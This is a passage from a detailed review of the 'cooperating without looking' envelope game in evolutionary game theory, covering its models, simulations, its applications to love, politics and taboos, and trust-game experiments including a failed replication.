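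In the published paper, Hoffman and colleagues call the worry about watching "moot" and support this with their proof that CWOL can be subgame perfect. But the proof concerns what player 2 should do after player 1 has looked. It doesn't give player 2 a reason to keep watching during the long stretches when nobody looks, which is when drift operates. The argument from occasional looking addresses drift better.

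Hilbe and colleagues mention another criticism of the proof, that it requires a player who has once looked to defect in every later round. A real person who looked would probably still cooperate when the temptation was low. In the example, player 2 should still leave such an opportunist, because player 2 loses 3.9 on average by staying. The criticism matters more if many lookers would always cooperate.

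Evolution also does not always lead to subgame perfect behaviour. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* (2021) suggests that researchers should ask why people have not evolved to play subgame perfect equilibria if they want to understand human morality. One of its examples is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Accepting any positive offer would be subgame perfect, but people often turn down small ones. People might likewise resent a calculating partner enough to leave even when leaving makes them worse off. Then watching could survive for reasons the envelope game leaves out.

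The game also assumes that watching takes no effort. Noticing whether a colleague hesitated takes little, but finding out whether a business partner has been talking to a competitor may take a lot. When nobody looks, watchers and tolerant partners do equally well, so any effort spent watching, however small, would leave watchers worse off. If watching lowered a partner's payoff by 0.1 over a whole relationship, the mix of CWOL and watching would therefore no longer be an equilibrium. With only CWOL players and opportunists in the first population, and watchers and tolerant partners in the second, the replicator dynamics would then cycle. Watchers would decline, opportunists would increase, watchers would recover and opportunists would decline again. The cycles would centre on 46% watchers and about 3.5% opportunists.

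*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) reports a similar effect in a model where observing what a partner has done lowers a player's payoff. In coordination games, where cooperation is the best reply to cooperation, reciprocators first make it safe to cooperate. Unconditional cooperators then displace them because they avoid the loss from monitoring. This displacement is harmless in a coordination game because nobody gains by exploiting a cooperator, but in the envelope game player 1 gains by exploiting a partner who has stopped watching.

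### A version without repetition

The repeated game has several equilibria and needs a long relationship to support CWOL. Hilbe and colleagues removed both features by letting player 2 decide before player 1 acts. Their game has four stages and is played once:

1. Chance makes player 1's temptation low with probability *p* and high otherwise.
2. Player 1 looks or doesn't look.
3. Player 2, who knows whether player 1 looked but not how large the temptation is, exits or continues. If player 2 exits, both get 0 and the game ends.
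4. Player 1 cooperates or defects.

Cooperation gives player 1 *a* and player 2 *b*, both positive. Defection gives player 1 *c*ₗ or *c*ₕ, as before, but *c*ₗ is now less than *a*, so player 1 prefers to cooperate when the temptation is low. This might happen when a helper also benefits from the task, or when helping improves the helper's reputation. The harm to player 2 is *d*ₗ when the temptation is low and *d*ₕ when it is high, and the two can differ. On average, the harm is great enough that player 2 would rather exit than deal with someone who always defects.

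Hilbe and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on *p* as follows. The numbers are for the values used in their simulations: *a* = *b* = 4, *c*ₗ = 1, *c*ₕ = 5, *d*ₗ = −2 and *d*ₕ = −10.

| Chance of a low temptation | With these numbers | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| *p* < (*c*ₕ − *a*)/(*c*ₕ − *c*ₗ) | Below 0.25 | Player 2 exits whether or not player 1 looks |
| (*c*ₕ − *a*)/(*c*ₕ − *c*ₗ) ≤ *p* < −*d*ₕ/(*b* − *d*ₕ) | From 0.25 to about 0.71 | Player 1 doesn't look, player 2 continues, and player 1 cooperates |
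| *p* ≥ −*d*ₕ/(*b* − *d*ₕ) | About 0.71 or more | Player 1 looks, player 2 continues anyway, and player 1 cooperates only if the temptation is low |

The proof works backwards from the last stage. A player 1 who has looked cooperates if the temptation is low, since cooperating yields 4 and defecting yields 1, and defects if it is high, since defecting then yields 5. A player 1 who hasn't looked expects *p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 4*p* from defecting, and so cooperates if this is at most 4, which requires *p* ≥ 0.25.

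Player 2 can foresee all this at stage 3. If player 2 continues with someone who hasn't looked, player 2 gets 4 when *p* ≥ 0.25 and takes a loss otherwise. Continuing with someone who has looked gives player 2 an average of 4*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 14*p* − 10, which is negative unless *p* is at least 10/14, or about 0.71.

Player 1 foresees player 2's decision at stage 2. If player 2 will continue whether or not player 1 looks, looking is better, because it yields 5 − *p* instead of 4. If player 2 will continue only with someone who hasn't looked, player 1 leaves the envelope shut and gets 4 instead of 0. If *p* is below 0.25, player 2 exits either way, so looking makes no difference. The argument also works with more than two possible temptations if we average those below *a* into one low temptation and those above *a* into one high one.

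In this version, player 2 has reason to exit even if a looker defects only when the temptation is high. At *p* = 0.4, for example, player 2 loses an average of 4.4 by continuing with a looker and nothing by exiting.

Under the theorem, making temptation rarer can reduce cooperation. At *p* = 0.7, player 1 always cooperates, because player 2 won't accept a looker. At *p* = 0.75, player 2 will accept one, and player 1 cooperates only three times out of four. Player 2's payoff falls from 4 to 0.5.

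### Imitation in the one-shot game

Hilbe and colleagues then replaced the reasoning players with imitators. They simulated two populations of 100, one for each role. A strategy for player 1 specified whether to look and whether to cooperate when the temptation was unknown, low or high, which makes 16 strategies. A strategy for player 2 specified whether to exit after a look and whether to exit otherwise, which makes four. From time to time one individual compared payoffs with another in the same population, and copied the other's strategy with probability

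1/(1 + e^(−β(π′ − π))),

where π is the individual's own payoff, π′ is the other's, and β is the strength of selection. At β = 0 people copy at random half the time, regardless of payoffs. At β = 10, the value in the main runs, they almost always copy someone who earns 1 more than they do and almost never someone who earns 1 less. Individuals also switched to a random strategy at a rate of 0.05 per time step.

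Every run began with player 1s who defected without looking and player 2s who always exited. At *p* = 0.1, player 2s kept exiting most of the time, so looking had no effect on payoffs and its frequency drifted. At *p* = 0.4, player 1s soon learned to cooperate without looking, and player 2s learned to continue. At *p* = 0.8, player 2s learned to accept looking, and player 1s cooperated when the temptation was low, which was in about 80% of games.

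The run at *p* = 0.4 started with no cooperation at all, and the order of moves helps explain how CWOL could still get going. As long as every player 2 exits, all player 1s earn 0, so cooperators are at no disadvantage. If a few player 2s happen to continue with people who haven't looked, player 1 earns 4 from them by cooperating without looking and only 3.4 by defecting without looking. Cooperation therefore spreads, and once about 63% of those who don't look are cooperators, player 2 also does better by continuing with them. But in the repeated game, player 2 can leave only after player 1 has acted, so a defector gains even from a partner who always leaves. The one-shot simulations therefore show how CWOL can spread from nothing, but only where a partner can refuse to deal with someone before that person can harm them.

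The runs also provide some evidence that watching can survive drift, since the populations were small enough for chance to play a part. But people often tried new strategies, so player 2s regularly met lookers whose defections they could avoid by watching. The runs used only one rate of experimentation, so they don't show whether watching would last if people hardly ever looked.

Selection must also be reasonably strong. Hilbe and colleagues found that the theorem predicted the outcome well when the strength of selection, β, was at least 1. When β was very small, payoffs hardly affected whom people copied, and all strategies were about equally common. About half of all games then reached the last stage and about a quarter ended in cooperation, whatever the value of *p*. Imitators therefore have to be able to see the advantage of not looking. This may be difficult where large temptations are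 rare, because an opportunist's partner can go a long time without being harmed.

Hilbe and colleagues also ran the simulation for 2,500 combinations of *p* and the pattern of harm, with a million updates for each. Cooperation was most frequent where the theorem predicts CWOL, and that range was widest when the most tempting defections did the most harm, since only *d*ₕ affects whether player 2 can tolerate an opportunist. If player 2 loses 10 from a defection when the temptation is high and 2 when it is low, player 2 rejects lookers up to *p* = 0.71. If the loss is 6 in both cases, player 2 rejects them only up to 0.6. If the loss is 2 when the temptation is high and 10 when it is low, player 2 accepts lookers from *p* = 0.33 onwards, and the range for CWOL shrinks to 0.25–0.33.

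### Related models since 2015

In later models, ignoring information, or proving one's loyalty, can also evolve in other ways. In the simulations in *Uncertainty about social interactions leads to the evolution of social heuristics* (van den Berg and Wenseleers, 2018), individuals face many kinds of interaction and cannot be sure which kind they are in. Even moderate uncertainty led to simple strategies that disregard information about the interaction, and these nearly doubled the rate of cooperation. These individuals ignore information because they are uncertain, whereas in the envelope game looking is free and always reveals the true temptation, and player 1 refrains from looking only because of player 2. Giving people accurate information in private could distinguish the two explanations. People who ignore information because it is unreliable should eventually learn to use it, while those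 who ignore it because a partner would distrust them should use it in private but still avoid being seen to seek it.

Quillien (2020), in *Evolution of conditional and unconditional commitment*, studies partners who can't observe each other's deliberations. Two players each decide whether to stay in a relationship or walk away. If both stay, each receives a private benefit, drawn at random between 0 and 1. A player who stays when the other leaves gets nothing, and a player who walks away gets a fixed amount that both players know. A player who suspects that the other may leave will stay only for a large benefit, which makes the other more likely to leave. Once walking away is worth more than 0.25, this distrust escalates until nobody stays, even though most pairs would gain more by staying together.

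Gifts can stop this, because someone who is about to leave gains nothing by persuading the other to stay, so only people who mean to stay have a reason to give one. If a gift lowers the giver's payoff by 0.04, relationships can survive even when walking away is worth up to 0.6, as long as people treat a gift as a promise to stay with anyone who gives one in return. Quillien found one other stable convention, in which a gift means that the giver will stay whether or not the other gives anything. As in the envelope game, people earn trust by doing something that would not suit an opportunist, but here their partners only need to see the gift, not how they decided to give it.

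## Not looking as a commitment, and how it can be faked

Unlike a gift, a decision not to find something out may leave nothing for others to see. Yet player 1 in the envelope game earns trust only because player 2 knows that the envelope stayed shut. This is an example of strategic ignorance, in which a person gains because others know that the person doesn't know something. For example, a colleague who doesn't know how long a paper is gets no credit for not knowing if the writer suspects them of having checked.

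The economist Thomas Schelling described early cases in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). When a couple argue by telephone about where to meet for dinner, one of them can win by naming a restaurant and hanging up. The other can no longer propose a different place, and must go along or eat alone. Similarly, a threat cannot deter someone who never receives it, so a person who expects one may benefit from being unreachable, provided that the person who would make the threat knows this. Ignorance helps one side resist the other in these cases, but in the envelope game it can help both, because player 1 avoids learning about a temptation that would hurt player 2 if player 1 gave in.

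### Frank's theory of emotional commitment

The economist Robert Frank had already offered another explanation of why people trust those who don't calculate. His main proposal, as summarised in *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012), is that emotions act as commitment devices. Guilt holds people back from cheating when they would gain by it, and anger drives them to punish a cheat even when they lose more than they gain by doing so.

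In *The function of love*, Gelbart, Walter and colleagues (2025) retell Frank's analogy between love and renting. A landlord would like to replace a tenant as soon as someone offers more, and a tenant would like to move as soon as a cheaper flat comes up. If both could, neither would trust the other enough to make renting worthwhile. A lease solves this problem by making it expensive to leave. Frank argued that love solves it for couples by weakening the wish to leave. A wife who married for the best terms on offer would leave if the actor Tom Selleck moved in next door and said he was available, but one who married for love might well stay.

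As Hilbe and colleagues point out, not looking is a very different type of commitment. Frank's lover stays even when staying is a loss. A player who doesn't look gives up only the chance to adjust to the temptation of the moment, and cooperates because that is the better choice given what they know. In the running example, the relationship is worth 5 to player 1 and the sealed envelope holds 3 on average, so player 1 needs no passion to resist it. Frank's lover would behave in the same way there, but not if the situation changed:

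| Situation | Frank's lover | Player who doesn't look |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed envelope, average temptation of 3 | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Sealed envelope, average temptation of 6 | Cooperates | Defects |
| A temptation of 12 in plain view | Cooperates | Defects |

Frank claimed only that love gives a reasonable chance of staying, so the middle column shows his theory at its strictest.

Critics of Frank ask why people would not evolve to be in love today and leave tomorrow, when leaving benefits them. Hoffman and colleagues require only that nobody can look while appearing not to, which they believe is more realistic. They may be right, because a partner then has to notice whether player 1 is looking now, instead of judging whether a feeling will last for years. But player 1 receives a new envelope in every round, so the partner has to keep watching.

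### Whether looking leaves a trace

The argument works only if looking leaves traces that player 1 can't easily suppress and that player 2 can read. Besides slow replies and revealing questions, Hoffman and colleagues point to physical signs of deliberation, which include wider pupils, a faster heart rate, and sometimes blushing or stammering.

However, these are signs of weighing a decision, and someone who looks may hardly need to weigh it. A colleague who has the paper as an attachment can open it, see the page count in a second and then reply enthusiastically. Trimmer, McElreath and colleagues raise this as a problem for standard economic models in general in *The Zoo of Models of Deliberate Ignorance*. If people could acquire and process information without effort or expense, they could look at it privately, so it is hard to see why they would choose to remain ignorant.

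How secretly someone can look depends on who has the information. Someone who wants to know whether an attractive neighbour is interested may have to flirt. Hilbe and colleagues give this as an example of looking that partners distrust. A business partner who wants to know what a competitor would pay has to ask the competitor. In both cases, at least one other person knows about the look and may tell others.

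Player 2 doesn't have to catch every look to deter looking, either. In the example, a secret look lets player 1 take 12 instead of 5 in one round out of ten, for an average gain of 0.7. In the other nine, player 1 cooperates but loses the rest of the relationship, worth 4, if player 2 noticed the look. Player 1 therefore gains nothing on average by looking if player 2 notices at least 0.7/3.6, or about 19%, of looks. If the high temptation were 30, player 2 would have to notice 69%. Moderately observant partners can therefore deter looking unless the rare temptations are very large.

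Faked spontaneity is harder to deal with. A colleague can agree at once to proofread a paper, open the file that evening, find 300 pages and think of an excuse. Agreeing quickly doesn't stop the colleague from finding out how big the task is before doing it. It may still help, because backing out now means breaking a promise as well as refusing a favour. But if that is why the colleague follows through, cooperation depends on the penalty for breaking the promise rather than on ignorance of the temptation. With a temptation of 12 and a relationship worth 5, the penalty would have to be at least 7.

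An opportunist can also copy the manner of someone who doesn't calculate. In *Cooperation investments*, Lie-Panis and Hilbe study when such copying is worthwhile. In their model, people can invest in making later cooperation easier for themselves, for example by learning the language of a new community, and potential partners can see whether they have done so. Once trusted, patient people cooperate and impatient people cheat. With the values used in the simulations, a cheat gains 0.25 from a partner's trust, so cheats copy any investment of 0.25 or less. Patient people will invest up to 1.5. An investment above 0.25 and up to 1.5 therefore identifies someone as patient. If a smaller investment is enough to earn trust, everyone makes it and partners learn nothing from it, although they may still trust people if enough of them are patient.

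A quick and cheerful yes takes no effort, so by this reasoning cheats will copy it unless something else prevents them. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that love, at least, may be difficult to fake because its displays arise automatically and would be hard to bring under conscious control. But they acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that people can't learn to display love while keeping track of what they would have to give up.

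Someone may also answer quickly because they already know what the request involves. An editor who has handled an author's last ten papers, for example, has a good idea of how long the next one will be. Similarly, player 1 can guess what is on the card even when player 2 sees that the envelope is shut. Not looking can therefore earn trust only where temptations are hard to predict and player 2 knows roughly how much player 1 knows. One remedy is to obtain the promise before the facts exist, as couples do when they vow to stay together for richer or poorer. But if the couple later can't avoid seeing the facts, they will need something like the kind of love Frank describes to keep the promise.

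Watchers can also mistake an innocent pause for a look, since people may hesitate because they are tired or wondering whether they are the right person to help. Experiments suggest that observers think less of a helper who hesitates. If watchers in the example left over an innocent pause in more than one round out of six, the relationship would be worth less than 3 to player 1, who would then do better to defect without looking. Watchers must therefore tolerate most innocent pauses while still noticing a fair share of real looks.

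### Caring as a rival explanation

People may also not ask about the cost because they care so much that the answer would make no difference. Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperating to show that you care*, describe a person as willing to help when the benefit to the other, multiplied by how much the person values the other relative to themselves, exceeds the cost. If you value a friend half as much as yourself, you will do a favour worth 30 to the friend whenever it costs you less than 15. If no such favour could cost more than 12, you have no reason to ask, and you would help even if your friend had never threatened to leave. Your friend can then infer from your not asking that you value them highly, and trust you for that reason.

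The two explanations differ over people who look and then help anyway. Barclay and colleagues argue that helping when it takes a large sacrifice shows how much the helper values the recipient. A colleague who asks how long the paper is, learns that it has 300 pages and reads it all should therefore gain trust, whereas a watcher in the envelope game would leave.

Barclay and colleagues' main example is the Martu, Aboriginal hunters in Australia's Western Desert. Women who hunt well often take home only a small portion of their catch, and those who share generously tend to pair up with other generous hunters. A hunter who divides her catch can see how much meat she is giving away, but her generosity still earns trust, so not looking can't be the only way to earn it.

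### Love and prenuptial agreements

Hoffman and colleagues see love as a case of cooperating without looking. Their example is Shakespeare's Juliet, who ignores Paris because she loves Romeo, although Paris is the more suitable match. They also observe that merely discussing the costs and benefits of a relationship, for example by suggesting a prenuptial agreement, can damage it. They argue this is because whoever suggests the agreement is looking at what they would gain by leaving.

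A simpler explanation is that people who expect to divorce are more likely to want a prenuptial agreement, so suggesting one reveals doubts. The terms of the agreement might show which explanation is better. Suppose a rich partner proposes terms that would make divorce ruinous for themselves. The proposal should reassure the other partner if people object to these agreements because they reveal doubts, but it should still hurt if people object to any calculation about leaving.

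Some evidence suggests that love makes people look less. Scientific American describes an experiment in which the psychologist Jon Maner asked people in committed relationships to write about either their love for their partner or a happy experience. Those who wrote about love then turned their attention away from attractive members of the opposite sex faster than from average-looking ones, while the others remained as distracted as before. *Pair-Bonding, Romantic Love, and Evolution*, a review of research from several disciplines, also concludes that love suppresses the search for other mates. But Frank would expect this too, and it doesn't show that people trust a partner for looking away.

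Gelbart and colleagues tested Frank's theory more directly. They asked 191 couples to rate their ideal partner, themselves and each other on 20 traits, then calculated what share of the other participants would suit each person less well than their actual partner did. People with fewer good alternatives were more in love. A share one standard deviation higher was associated with 0.21 standard deviations more love, and in a second sample of 522 couples the figure was 0.19. Both associations weakened but remained when the calculation used only the partners' ratings of themselves, so they don't arise only because people in love idealise each other.

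Gelbart and colleagues count this against Frank, because love seems weakest where couples most need it to resist temptation. They propose instead that love discourages other people from pursuing someone who is visibly attached. They give the example of Liu Yuchen, a former Olympian who proposed publicly at the Paris Olympics. His ring came from a company that lets each customer buy only one in a lifetime, so anyone he courted later would know he had already given his away.

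The finding is less of a problem for Hoffman and colleagues, who expect love to depend on a person's alternatives in the long run but not on a single attractive one. The surveys measured something closer to the long-run dependence. But the results also fit the simple idea that people love those who come closest to their ideal, which requires no strategy.

*Can Strategic Ignorance Explain the Evolution of Love?* (Bear and Rand, 2019) raises a more serious objection to applying the idea to love. Bear and Rand built a more detailed model of romantic relationships and found that selection usually favours people who keep looking for someone better and let their partners do the same. They expect not looking to evolve only if being left is extremely harmful.

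This may be partly because only player 1 has an envelope in the envelope game, so player 2 gives up no opportunity of their own by insisting that it stay shut. In a romance, either partner may meet someone better, and a couple who agree not to look both give up that chance, so the agreement is worthwhile only if being left would be very bad. The envelope game has a milder version of this condition, since player 2 has reason to object to an opportunist only if a defection does enough harm.

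If Bear and Rand are right, devotion should matter most to people who have the most to lose from a separation. *Love as a Commitment Device* (Kowal, Bode and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 86,310 people in 90 countries about how likely they would be to marry someone who had every quality they wanted but whom they did not love. Women, people with poorer financial prospects and people with more children placed more importance on love. The difference between women and men was about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the other two associations were very small. People in more developed countries also placed more importance on love, although many of them could probably better afford a separation. The survey therefore supports the prediction only weakly, and it measured what people want from a marriage, not whether they stop looking for other partners once they are married.

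### Principled politicians

Hoffman and colleagues describe a politician who once opposed gay marriage but supports it now that it is popular. Gay rights activists have reason to expect this support to end if the cause becomes unpopular or puts a large donation at risk. Women's rights activists should be wary too, even if the politician has always supported them, because the politician might drop them just as readily.

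Voters could reach the same conclusion without caring how the politician makes decisions, because a change of position may suggest that other changes will follow. To separate the two explanations, one could ask voters about a politician who commissions a poll, learns that one of his or her positions is unpopular and keeps it anyway. Voters who judge by the record should trust this politician, while voters who object to looking should still have doubts.

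Prior knowledge is a particular problem in politics because newspapers print the polls, so politicians can hardly avoid learning which positions are popular. A politician who sticks to an unpopular principle usually knows what they stand to lose, and so is either cooperating with looking or committed in the way that Frank described. Voters who reward conviction also give politicians a reason to fake it, for instance by hiding their pollsters.

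### Kant on using people

Immanuel Kant argued that we must never treat people merely as means, but always also as ends in themselves. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that we recoil from people who use others, even when everyone benefits for now, because such people are liable to mistreat their partners once it becomes expedient. They give the example of dwarf-tossing, in which people with dwarfism are paid to let others throw them for entertainment. Many see this as a violation of dignity, even though the participants are willing. Hoffman and colleagues add that this aversion may explain why we judge torture to be worse than imprisonment.

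People can object to dwarf-tossing and torture without predicting how those responsible will treat their friends. Dwarf-tossing may humiliate other people with dwarfism who never agreed to it, and torture causes terrible pain. The explanation from trust would be more convincing if people who condemn dwarf-tossing also expected its spectators to be unreliable partners.

Kant's own examples only partly match the envelope game. He describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because it is good for business, and denies that this honesty has moral worth. The shopkeeper resembles an opportunist. But Kant does see moral worth in a man who has lost all sympathy through grief but still helps others because it is his duty. This man may know full well how much he gives up by helping. Kant thinks moral worth depends on the principle a person acts on, and someone can act from duty even after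 opening the envelope. The envelope game may help to explain why people admire those who act on principle, but it doesn't settle whether Kant was right about moral worth.

### Taboos and those who pay for them

Hoffman and colleagues treat considering a taboo trade-off as a form of looking, and note that people judge it more harshly the longer it lasts. In their view, parents who think about selling their child show that they don't hold such values sacred in general, so others may not trust them with the elderly or shared resources either. Reacting with disgust can help people avoid such partners and signal that they would never consider the trade themselves.

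But a long pause also suggests that the person came close to accepting. So observers may be judging how much the person values the child, as in Barclay and colleagues' account, rather than objecting to the act of considering. Other taboos don't fit the envelope game well. Hilbe and colleagues mention eating beef in India as something people may not even consider, but it is hard to say which partner would suffer greatly if someone did it. That taboo may serve more to show who belongs to a community.

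Hoffman and colleagues warn that laws against taboo trade-offs can reward their advocates at the expense of others. The same reasoning suggests why such laws might be hard to change. Anyone who proposes to weigh the harm done by a ban on euthanasia, for instance, will seem to be looking and may lose others' trust. A harmful taboo could therefore survive for a long time, but people would also refuse to discuss the harm done by a useful one, so their refusal is no evidence of how much harm a taboo does.

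## Experiments: are people who do not check the cost trusted, and do they deserve it?

In the envelope game, player 1 leaves the envelope shut because player 2 is watching, and player 2 is right to trust player 1 for it. If people behave in a similar way, experiments should find three things:

- People check the cost of helping less often when others can see whether they check.
- Observers place more trust in people who help without checking.
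- People who help without checking are in fact more trustworthy.

Any one of these can be true without the others. For instance, people might hide their calculations from observers who don't mind calculation, or observers might distrust people who check even though those people are as reliable as anyone else.

### The original experiments

*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reports two online experiments that tested all three predictions. Two of its four authors, Hoffman and Nowak, had created the 2015 model. In each experiment, one participant first decided whether to pay to help someone else. Another participant, the observer, then decided how much money to entrust to the first, who could return some of it or keep it all.

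In one experiment, participants could choose whether to find out exactly how much helping would cost before they decided. In the other, everyone saw the cost and the researchers timed how long each person thought about it. Some participants knew that an observer would learn how they had reached their decision, while others knew that the observer would learn only what they had decided.

Jordan and colleagues found that participants were more likely to help without calculating when observers could see how they decided. A wish to save effort can't explain this difference, because checking a cost takes the same effort whether or not anyone is watching. Observers also trusted uncalculating helpers more, and these helpers turned out to be more trustworthy.

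### A failed replication

In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) randomly chose one of Jordan and colleagues' two experiments and retested a single central result from it. This was part of a project that repeated 26 experiments from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, all of which had recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small tasks. With 1,826 participants, compared with 735 in the original test, they found no statistically significant effect.

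Holzmeister and colleagues are unlikely to have missed an effect of the original size, because their larger sample was designed to give them a 90% chance of detecting an effect two thirds that size. They also found that their estimate differed from the original one (*P* = 0.039). These figures imply that the effect they found was roughly a fifth as large as the original. The margin of error runs from slightly below zero to about three fifths of the original, so a smaller effect may still exist.

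The failed replication counts against only one result, and Holzmeister and colleagues caution that the outcome for one result need not carry over to the rest of a paper. Such failures were common in their project. Only 14 of the 26 results replicated, and the effects they found were on average 45% as large as the original ones.

Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, also repeated Jordan and colleagues' experiment on checking costs and report results for all three predictions. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists only the failed replication described above.

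### A larger test with five experiments

Engeler and Raihani recruited British participants through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. They ran five experiments with about 1,306 pairs of people in each, and a journal accepted their plan before they collected the data. The first experiment, on helping, went as follows:

1. Both members of a pair read about two earlier players. One had sent all of their 10p to the other, the experimenters had tripled it to 30p, and the other had kept everything. (The researchers had invented these two players.)
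2. One member of the pair, the potential helper, received 10p and could spend some of it to give the victim 15p. This would cost between nothing and 10p. The potential helper could check the exact cost, which was always 5p, or decide without checking.
3. The other member, the observer, also received 10p and chose how much to send to the potential helper. The experimenters tripled this amount.
4. The potential helper chose what percentage of the tripled amount to send back.

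Every observer could take into account whether the other person had helped, but in only half the pairs could the observer also consider whether that person had checked the cost. Observers chose an amount for each kind of person they might be paired with, so those who could consider checking decided separately about helpers who had checked and helpers who hadn't.

The amount an observer sends measures trust, and the percentage returned measures trustworthiness. The table shows the averages for the first experiment. The last column, calculated from the percentages returned, shows what an observer who sent all 10p could expect to get back.

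| What the person did | Share of the 10p that observers sent | Share of the tripled money returned | Return on 10p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped without checking | 63.4% | 48.7% | 14.6p |
| Checked, then helped | 60.6% | 43.5% | 13.1p |
| Checked, then didn't help | 29.8% | 21.3% | 6.4p |
| Neither checked nor helped | 28.8% | 15.7% | 4.7p |

Whether someone helped mattered much more than whether they had checked the cost. Observers sent helpers more than twice as much money as they sent people who refused, and they were right to, since sending money paid off on average only if the recipient had helped.

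### Checking less in front of others

When observers couldn't see whether potential helpers had checked the cost, 78% of helpers checked it, compared with 69% when observers could see. This is strong evidence for the first prediction, because a difference this large would arise less than once in a thousand times if being observed had no effect.

Even so, most people checked in plain view, whereas nobody looks in the envelope game's CWOL equilibrium. One reason may be that not checking brought so little reward. Observers sent about 0.3p more to helpers who hadn't checked than to those who had, which became about 0.85p after tripling. Since helpers kept slightly more than half of what they received, they gained less than half a penny. But by not checking, they risked having to pay up to 10p to help.

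It is perhaps surprising that visibility made any difference when the reward was so small. Participants may have overestimated how much observers would care. They may also have been following a habit from everyday life, where asking how long a paper is can offend a colleague whose goodwill is worth far more than half a penny.

Visibility may also make not checking a less reliable sign of character. Only 22% of people left the cost unchecked when nobody could see, compared with 31% when observers could. Assuming that being watched made nobody more likely to check, nearly three in ten of those who didn't check in public would have checked in private. This wouldn't matter in the envelope game, because player 1 is reliable as long as the envelope stays shut. But an observer who takes not checking as evidence of a generous nature will sometimes be wrong.

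### Whether observers reward it

The evidence that observers trust people more for not checking the cost is weaker. Observers sent 63.4% of their money to helpers who hadn't checked and 60.6% to those who had. This difference was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.13) in the test that Engeler and Raihani had chosen in advance as decisive.

Two other analyses gave more support for an effect. Engeler and Raihani calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit the hypotheses of an effect and of no effect. It was 6 in favour of an effect; they treat 3 as weak evidence and 10 as substantial. They then looked only at the 306 of 653 observers who had answered at least seven of eight comprehension questions correctly. These observers sent 68.3% to helpers who hadn't checked and 62.7% to those who had, a statistically significant difference (*P* = 0.04).

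The main test and the Bayes factor may disagree because they treat the observers differently. Every observer decided how much to send to each kind of helper, so the most informative comparison is between the two amounts that the same person sent. The main test's margin of error is about what it would be if two unrelated groups of people had made the decisions, which makes a small difference harder to detect. The Bayesian analysis accounted for some people generally sending more than others.

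The result for observers who understood the game well could also reflect either a real effect or chance. People who misunderstand the rules may answer nearly at random, which would hide a real effect. But the paper tests several dozen hypotheses, often on both the full sample and the smaller one, so a few results at *P* = 0.04 would probably occur by chance. The effect on trust is therefore probably real but small, perhaps 3% to 6% of the amount the observer could give.

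The envelope game might predict a small effect here, because watching whether partners look is worthwhile only if those who look do more harm than good. In this experiment, an observer who sent 10p to a helper who had checked could expect 13.1p back. An observer who knew this and cared only about money would have sent everything to both kinds of helper. A fairer test of watching would use a game in which people who check are not worth dealing with on average. The predicted effect should be much larger there, and if observers still barely responded, that would be strong evidence against the model.

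The experiment also shows that people who check the cost can still gain trust by helping. Helpers who had checked received twice as much as people who had checked and then refused to help. Observers who trusted only people who didn't check would have treated both groups alike. Observers seem to treat checking as a minor flaw in someone who goes on to help, which fits Barclay and colleagues' view that people look for signs of how much someone cares.

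### Whether those who don't check return more

Helpers who hadn't checked the cost returned 48.7% of the money they received, compared with 43.5% for helpers who had checked. This difference of 5.2 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance (*P* < 0.001, Bayes factor = 97). The figures cover all 1,101 helpers, including those who knew observers wouldn't find out whether they had checked.

The difference is still modest compared with the variation among individuals, whose returns had a standard deviation of between 19 and 20 percentage points in each group. If returns followed a bell curve, there would be about a 57% chance that a randomly chosen helper who hadn't checked returned more than a randomly chosen one who had. Observers would judge helpers more accurately by considering whether they checked, but would still often misjudge individuals.

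Not checking was a good sign only in people who helped. Among those who refused, people who hadn't checked returned less than those who had (15.7% compared with 21.3%). This difference could be due to chance, because only 210 people refused, but the contrast with helpers was statistically significant. The contrast makes sense because helping might have cost nothing. Someone who refused without checking was unwilling to help even for free, while someone who checked might have helped if the cost had been lower.

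Another experiment gave a different answer on trustworthiness, which Capraro and Kuilder (2016) state in the title of their paper, *To Know or Not to Know? Looking at Payoffs Signals Selfish Behavior, but It Does Not Actually Mean So*. If they are right, observers who distrust people for looking are mistaken. By contrast, Engeler and Raihani found a clear difference in behaviour between people who looked and people who did not, but a doubtful difference in how much others trusted them. Both results could be right, because whether looking reveals selfishness may depend on why people look. The more people check the cost out of curiosity, or because the button is there, the less checking reveals about them.

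### What the trust game leaves out

In the envelope game, player 1 is reliable because they don't know the cost of cooperating. But when helpers in the trust game decide how much money to return, they know exactly what share they could keep, whether or not they checked the cost of helping earlier.

The experiments therefore test whether people who don't check the cost are more generous in general, not whether being unaware of the temptation keeps someone cooperating. The results of Jordan and colleagues, and those of Engeler and Raihani, fit the envelope game no better than they fit the idea that caring people don't bother to ask about costs.

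The first stage can't fill this gap either, because the cost of helping was always 5p. Most people helped, and nobody who checked found that helping would cost the full 10p. The experiment therefore can't show whether people who check refuse to help when it is expensive, which player 2 has reason to fear. Researchers could test this by making the cost usually low but occasionally very high, and letting pairs continue or end their relationship after each round. They could then see whether people who check defect in the expensive rounds, and whether their partners leave before that happens.

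The amounts of money were also very small. In the model, not looking is most valuable when a rare betrayal would do great harm, but an observer in these experiments could lose at most 10p. Small stakes make it easier to be generous and give observers less reason to study each other closely.

### Punishers who don't check

Besides helping others at their own expense, some people also pay to punish those who mistreat someone else. A person who punishes a cheat without asking what it will cost might seem principled, just as an uncalculating helper might. Engeler and Raihani tested this with the same design, except that participants could pay to take 15p from the cheat instead of paying to give 15p to the victim.

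People again checked the cost less often when observers could see them do it. The share who checked the cost of punishing fell from 67% to 54%, a larger drop than for helping. But observers didn't reward punishers for not checking. They sent 48.8% of their money to punishers who hadn't checked and 51.5% to those who had. This difference ran opposite to the prediction but was not statistically significant. Punishers who hadn't checked returned slightly more, 46.1% compared with 43.8%, but this difference could also be due to chance.

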